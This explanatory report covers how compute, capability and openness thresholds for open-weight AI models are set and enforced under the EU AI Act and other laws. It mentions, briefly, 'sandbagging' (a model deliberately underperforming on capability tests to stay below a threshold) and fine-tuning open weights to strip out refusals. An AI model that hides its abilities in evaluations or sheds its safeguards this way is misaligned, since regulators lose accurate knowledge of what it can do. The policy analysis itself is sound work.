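# Compute, capability and openness thresholds for open-weight AI models, and how they are enforced

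## What open-weight models and regulatory thresholds are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, regardless of its licence or what else the developer withholds. Current examples include Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Ergo, from Amazon. Governments that regulate AI commonly decide which obligations apply to which developers by setting thresholds based on how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, or how much of it the developer released. Open-weight models fit these rules awkwardly because publishing a model is already a kind of disclosure and also puts the model beyond its developer's control.

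### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most of these laws concern general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output for an example is wrong. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

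The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for policymakers, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model meant to help doctors. Developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

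Pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. Developing a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the computation goes into pre-training. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the results of pre-training for free and can cheaply redo the fine-tuning for their own purposes. For example, a hospital can adapt the model to its own records, and someone else can train it to stop refusing requests.

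### From hosted access to full release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* orders the ways developers can share a model, from fully closed to fully open. In the table below, an API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) |
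| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Study the training as well, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
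| Weights, data and code, without restrictions | Study, rebuild and reuse everything | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

For a regulator, the important change happens when a model's weights become downloadable. Until then, every request passes through computers that the developer or its host controls, so someone can log it, filter it or cut the customer off. Once the weights can be downloaded, nobody has that control over every request.

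People often call all downloadable models "open source", but most don't meet the software world's standard for the term. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence, while most downloadable models come without their training code or data, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which has long defined the term for software. None included the description of training data that the definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 among those that do come with data and code, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

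The AI Act has its own definition of "open source". A model qualifies if its licence meets the Act's conditions, its weights, architecture and usage information are public, and it is available without payment. Its training data can remain secret.

### Counting training compute

Regulators usually measure the size of a training effort by the number of arithmetic operations it took. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP here refers to a total count, while chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for speed, in operations per second.

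For language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it processes. A token is a word or part of one, and the parameters are roughly the model's weights. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) set out this estimate for research purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now include it as one way for developers to work out whether a model meets a compute threshold.

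The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the operations that depend on how much text the model processes at once, because these are a small share of the total in large models. The formula also assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. This is false for a "mixture of experts" model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts only the active sub-networks. Outsiders can find the number of parameters in an open-weight model from the download, but they must usually rely on the developer for the number of training tokens, if the developer discloses it.

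### What a threshold is

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value. Those who surpass the value face more scrutiny. Thresholds are an old regulatory tool. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

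Every threshold rule is crude. Most risks rise gradually, but obligations change abruptly at the threshold, so two nearly identical models can end up with very different obligations. The quantity used is also usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Lawmakers who set a threshold in FLOP, for example, care about what a model might do, and they assume that a larger training run produces a more capable model.

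A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or presumption applies. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its upper tier, for systemic-risk models. A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model's score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. An openness threshold is the amount a developer must release to be exempt from certain duties.

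Crossing the openness threshold reduces a developer's regulatory burden, whereas crossing the compute or capability threshold adds to it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. They score a model's openness as ω, from 0 for no release to 1 for everything public with no restrictions on use, and let the regulator set a threshold θ. If ω is at least θ, the model counts as open and its developer gets the exemptions. Otherwise, the developer bears a regulatory cost p. They acknowledge that the single scale is an abstraction. It hides the difficulty of comparing a model that has public training data and a restrictive licence with one that has secret data and a permissive licence, since deciding which is more open requires first deciding what openness is for.

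The three quantities also become known at different times and to different people, which affects enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and so has time to prepare, but can test capabilities only once the model exists. Openness is settled on the day of release. Compute is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check. Anyone can see what a developer has published and rerun a capability test, but confirming a compute figure may require access to records of the machines used for training.

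### Why open weights pull the rules both ways

The European Commission says it regulates open-source models more lightly because they support research and innovation and their openness provides transparency. Requiring developers to describe a model's architecture to the authorities achieves little when the architecture is already online. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that outsiders with the weights can look for flaws, compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. Some safety research is impossible through an API because it needs direct access to the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite the independent safety work that followed the release of DeepSeek R1.

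There is also an economic argument. Open weights let people who cannot afford to train a leading model adapt one to a minority language, or run one on their own premises to keep sensitive data there. A developer that gives its model away can no longer charge directly for its use, so it has less income from the model to pay for compliance.

However, the transparency argument applies only to what a developer releases. It is hard to tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that no one can reproduce the training from the weights alone. Openness is a good reason to excuse a developer from describing what it has published, but a weak reason to excuse it from describing what it has withheld.

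The basic drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the release is permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. A platform can take a model down, which stops casual users, but downloaded copies keep working. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

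The safeguards are also easy to remove. A filter that screens requests or answers is separate software, and a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them, and people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. The developer will not see any of this, because the model no longer runs on its computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a problem that countries share, since the weights cross borders as easily as any other file.

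How much danger this adds is less certain. The largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. OpenAI reported that even deliberately harmful fine-tuning did not bring its gpt-oss models up to high capability thresholds, though it was testing its own product. Many suggest judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and tools. This is sensible for a single release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases can add up to a large one. A regulator who approves each model because the previous one was nearly as capable would never have a reason to refuse one.

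Much of the disagreement is about capability. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk, and there is little reason to burden its developer. That reasoning applies to fewer of the leading open-weight models than it once did. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index and found on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a publicly available closed model first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Companies may have had stronger private models before those dates, so the true gap could be larger. Even so, if a closed model has a dangerous ability, lawmakers may have only months before a model with a similar ability is available for download.

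The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look because they mostly concern different duties. Visibility is a reason to drop paperwork about facts already public, while irreversibility is a reason to test more rigorously before release, since the developer has few ways to correct a mistake afterwards. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluations should flag an open-weight model at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their conclusion carries some weight because several of them work at Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models and would be subject to the stricter standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes that demonstrated safety determine how open a release may be. The AI Act is coarser, exempting open-source models from some duties unless they are systemic-risk models.

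### From threshold to response

A threshold affects developers only through the duties it triggers, such as documenting a model, testing it or reporting accidents, and through the enforcement of those duties. To enforce them, somebody has to detect that a developer has crossed the threshold and failed to meet its duties. Detection can lead to a penalty, and the developer responds to the penalty or, more often, to the prospect of one. It may comply, train a smaller model, release less or more than it had planned, keep the model out of the country concerned, or carry on as before and treat any fine as a business expense.

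A weakness at one point in this sequence weakens the rest. A developer has to weigh the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, against the cost of compliance, which includes lost revenue as well as spending. Even a fine of many millions is therefore a small threat if the regulator has little chance of proving the breach. With open weights, a penalty that arrives after release can influence the developer's next model but cannot bring back the copies of the last one.

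## How compute thresholds are set and measured

The AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers, and the European Commission relies mainly on training compute to place them. A model normally enters the lower tier at 10^23 FLOP and the upper tier, for systemic-risk models, at 10^25. Most other jurisdictions with a compute threshold start at 10^26. Whether a model reaches a threshold depends a good deal on which compute its developer has to count.

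### General-purpose models: 10^23 FLOP

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform and sets no compute threshold for the definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

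The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and a recital of the Act gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the final guidelines raised the threshold tenfold from the draft's 10^22 and added the test of output types. The Commission says it raised the threshold because the models below 10^23 in its earlier list came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

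The threshold is based on training compute, not model size. Among the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has just 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

This threshold has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it competently handles a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it can change this threshold by revising them, without amending the law.

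### Systemic-risk models: 10^25 FLOP

The Act itself sets the upper line. It reserves this tier for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is a capability threshold, but the Act uses compute as a proxy and presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP meets it. The Commission can also designate models below the line, on grounds that the next section covers.

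A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects a compute estimate before the run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its total, including any training after release. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it.

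The developer can use the notification to contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model whose risks the developer has mitigated still belongs in the upper tier. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and, if it agrees, end on the day it informs the developer.

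Which models count as "most advanced" changes over time, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until it is amended. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary through a delegated act, a measure that lets the Commission change certain parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in July that the Commission would soon brief member states on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. However, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

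The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the compute threshold. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. The threshold therefore still dated from 2023 when the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

### The 10^26 line in other jurisdictions

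President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order is no longer in force (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's rules under its AI Basic Act use the same threshold.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What crossing it means |
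|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus output types | The model is probably general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes systemic risk |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | The developer reported to the federal government |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety duties can apply |

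The gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 matters particularly for open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That puts it well inside the EU's upper tier, but it is less than half the compute that would make it a frontier model in California.

### What developers must count

The Act measures cumulative compute for the 10^25 threshold. As a general rule, the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with the exceptions in the table below. Synthetic data here means training examples that a model generated. Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "parent" model, which is usually larger.

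| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Generating samples that the developer then discards | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or started from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
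| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. For models outside the upper tier, the count includes only compute that directly changes the weights.

Every operation counts the same toward a compute threshold, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it can do more operations on the same budget and will reach the threshold sooner.

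Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. This margin is reasonable because developers have to produce the estimate before training starts, but it makes the threshold less precise. A developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and stay below the threshold, even though the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must still document its method and assumptions, which gives the AI Office something to check. The section on detection covers how well the AI Office can check them.

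### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

training compute = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip in operations per second (H), and the share of that peak that the developer achieved (U). In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of a small language model reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. The Commission assumes that the developer achieved half of that speed, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

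Utilisation (U) is usually the least certain number. Developers know how many chips they used and for how long, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours must guess U, and the compute estimate will be off by the same percentage as the guess.

The architecture-based approach counts the arithmetic itself. For many language models this means the formula from the previous section, six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

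6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's upper line. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from almost as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture of experts, though, and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is a third of the upper threshold. Counting all 671 billion of its parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 operations, far above the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission recommends it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, developers have to count the operations the model actually performs.

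Both sums cover only the main body of training text. A developer whose total was near the threshold would also have to add the compute used to generate synthetic data and for post-training.

### How many models are above the lines

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It counted each large training run once and ignored variants. At least four of the 33 have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2.

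Many of these figures are rough. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the 10^25 threshold. Such an estimate might justify asking a developer for its records, but it would be poor evidence for a fine.

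The number of models above 10^25 is almost certainly much larger now, although there seems to be no reliable count for 2026. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26, and therefore also above 10^25, by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 is more than 200. The first model Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above the lower EU threshold of 10^23.

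In the same projection, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. If the Commission raised the EU's threshold to 10^26, the new threshold would therefore be as far behind the frontier after about 18 months as the old one was when it was replaced.

It is harder to say which open-weight models of 2026 are above 10^25 FLOP. The obvious candidate is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but the training compute of a sparse model depends on how many parameters it uses per token and how many tokens it was trained on. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for the earlier Kimi K2, K3 would exceed the threshold if it used more than about 108 billion parameters per token, or 3.8% of the total.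 At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 5.5%, K3 would have used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At Kimi K2's ratio of about 3.2%, it would be just short, at 8.3 × 10^24. More training data or heavy post-training would put it above the threshold even at the lower ratio, so K3 is probably above 10^25, but this arithmetic can't establish it.

An official list should eventually settle such questions. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list can only include models that developers have notified to the Commission or that the Commission has identified itself.

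### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who adapt open-weight models rarely take on the obligations of a provider. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

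For Llama 3.1 405B, one third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of medical records would use about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the compute needed to become a provider.

Modifiers don't always know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes one third of the threshold for the original model's category, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The substitute can be much stricter than one third of the actual compute. For DeepSeek-V3, one third of the actual compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times the substitute of 3.3 × 10^22. When a developer doesn't disclose its compute, some modifiers can therefore count as providers when they otherwise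 would not.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion and described it as forward-looking. A modification that probably meets it appeared within a year. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the Commission's threshold. The ratio is approximate because the evidence is a social media post repeated on a blog, but it would have to be badly wrong for Cursor to fall below the threshold.

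Modification on this scale can also move a model into the upper tier, because the compute used to train the starting weights counts towards the developer's total. If a company used three times DeepSeek-V3's original training compute to train it further, it would add 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the existing 3.3 × 10^24. The total, 1.3 × 10^25, would exceed the 10^25 threshold, although neither amount does so alone.

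The one-third rule sensibly spares small developers, but it is a weak guide to danger because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes far too little compute to make anyone a provider. The criterion also compares each modification with the original model, so on its face two companies could each add a quarter of the original compute, one after the other, without either becoming a provider. However, the Commission calls the figure indicative and could consider such a case individually.

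### How capable models stay below a line

Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, which is why Epoch AI could infer compute from benchmark scores. But compute is often a poor guide to the capability of an individual model. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute, yet it scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities applies to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3.

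Sparse architecture explains part of this, because an accurate count of a sparse model's operations is low. Better data and training methods also help. American export controls have given Chinese developers another reason to use less compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not "simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency, according to Fortune. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, so anyone can download many of the models that compute thresholds are most likely to miss.

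A developer can also build on models that someone else has trained. Ansari summarises Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model. The EU's accounting covers much of the reuse because it includes the compute used to train inherited weights.

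Distillation is the large exception. Suppose a parent model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates one trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on the data uses another 1.8 × 10^23. The student's total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the upper threshold. This excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent. If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the compute used to generate it need not count either, and the total falls to 1.8 × 10^23.

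The Commission exempted public synthetic data for a practical reason, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The exemption for parent models is harder to justify on the Act's own logic, because what the parent learned contributes to the student's capabilities. The student usually remains weaker than its parent, which limits the harm from this exemption. Developers do train on the output of other companies' models. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune.

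Inference is the computation a model does when somebody uses it. With more of it, a model can often solve harder problems, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari points out that none of the training thresholds in force attaches any duty to inference compute, and suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, so they are little guide to the size of the effect. The EU does count inference in one situation, when a developer uses it to make private training data.

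The developer of a closed model decides how much inference each customer can buy, but users of an open-weight model decide this themselves, and they may run it for longer or connect it to better tools than its developer tried. No figure that the developer reports at release can include the effects of this later use. Hooker, whose argument Ansari also cites, concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable.

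### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms and defend a more modest use of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, which should then inform decisions about safeguards. Compute is available before training, is easy to estimate, and gives a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold leaves out academics and small companies without a special exemption. Ansari, despite the criticisms, agrees that compute is useful for screening.

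The alternatives to compute are not ready to replace it. Capability tests cost more, and their results are open to dispute. The Commission's research centre consulted a pool of outside experts on how to categorise models, and the European Commission (2025) lists six reports from this work. The Commission considers compute the most suitable measure for now, though the guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks in future.

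The strength of the filter argument depends on what happens to the models the filter catches. False alarms are acceptable if they lead only to a conversation. In the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP brings the full set of systemic-risk duties at once, and they stay in force while the developer argues that its model is harmless. This is more than Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports, and it helps explain why France and Germany wanted the threshold raised.

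Raising the compute threshold would exclude models like Llama 3.1 405B, which are no longer close to the frontier. It would still miss models like DeepSeek-V3, which are already below the threshold, and it would miss others too. These omissions matter more when the weights are open, because regulators who designate a model late cannot recall the copies. The strongest reason to keep a compute threshold for open-weight models is that it can alert a regulator before release, and a higher threshold would do this for fewer models.

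## Capability, reach and company size as triggers

The EU AI Act's legal test asks whether a model's "high-impact capabilities" put it among the most advanced, and its compute threshold is a shortcut for that test. California and New York add a test of the developer's revenue. In 2026 the US federal government acted against particular models without publishing any threshold.

### A bar that moves with the frontier

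The European Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as the most advanced models improve, so a model that would have met it in 2024 may fall well short in 2026. The Act does not define how close to the best model counts as a match. The Commission can specify benchmarks for this in a delegated act, but does not appear to have done so.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a method in a study for the Commission's research centre. A tester runs the model on a set of benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then combines the results:

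capability score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its total reaches that of a reference model the regulator chooses. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks is not tested on the full set, which saves work.

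The method works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In earlier research that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three components explained 97% of the variation between models. But a general score can miss a model with one unusual strength. For example, a mediocre model trained intensively on virology might still get an ordinary overall score.

Which models qualify depends mostly on the reference model. The study uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as its example, and almost every leading open-weight model of 2026 would qualify against it. If the reference were the best closed model on the market, probably none would, since Raschka's comparison puts even Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. An open-weight model that always trailed by three months would then never qualify, even though it could do everything that had counted as high-impact three months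 earlier. With a reference about six months old, both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference every six months, which would give roughly this result if the regulator picked the best model each time.

This kind of test is easier to run on an open-weight model, because the AI Office can download the model and test it without the developer's help. Hobbhahn and colleagues worry about "sandbagging", where a company deliberately makes its model underperform to stay below the threshold. Sandbagging is riskier with an open-weight model, because outsiders can fine-tune it and may bring out the hidden ability.

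The notification rules also have a gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as a systemic-risk model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of its compute. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks, it recognises only compute-based triggers for the duty to notify. A developer that matches the most advanced models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a systemic-risk model but no clear duty to notify the Commission.

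### Rebutting the presumption

A developer can argue that a model exceeding 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the upper tier, but must supply the evidence. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the European Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The developer should submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts extrapolated, for example, from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises describing anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data, the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once. The case is harder to make for models further above the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

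Safeguards, even planned ones, count towards the developer's duties but not towards a rebuttal. This is the right approach for open-weight models in particular, since a model that is harmless only because it refuses dangerous requests may become harmful soon after release.

A developer whose rebuttal succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it. With open weights, someone else could cause such a change by fine-tuning the model and making it much more capable. The guidelines don't specify whether the original developer would have to report that.

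The Commission compares a model with the frontier at the time of notification, so a developer can rebut the classification more easily for an old design than for a new one. A developer notifying the Commission of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have had a weak case in 2024 but would have a strong one today. Article 52 ties the rebuttal to the notification and provides for later reassessment only where the Commission designated the model, so it gives developers no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the tier through compute and has since become ordinary.

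### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output
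- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law, says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex does not mention whether the weights are downloadable, but recital 111 says that thresholds could take into account how a developer will place a model on the market. That gives the Commission some support for setting a lower threshold for open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Recital 112 adds that early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder after release.

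When duties begin matters more than the list of criteria. If a developer should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties apply from the day the model met the test, and the developer may face a fine for failing to notify. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties apply only from the day it informs the developer. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for reassessment if it has new reasons. Designation of an open-weight model below 10^25 FLOP will usually come after release, because the developer does not have to announce the model beforehand.

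Of the criteria, reach fits open weights worst. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a company that downloads weights need not register with anyone. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) rejected download counts as a substitute because they don't show how many people use a model, when, or in which country. They propose that every large host of a model, including companies that host someone else's open weights, report its monthly users to the regulator, which would add them up. They don't address whether the Act allows this, and they exclude people who run a model only for themselves.

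Leaving out those private users is reasonable because Röttger and colleagues are concerned with biases that shift public opinion when millions of people use the same model. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a cyberattack or a biological weapon, one malicious user with a copy of the model is enough, so a count of users gives little information about the risks that make open weights contentious.

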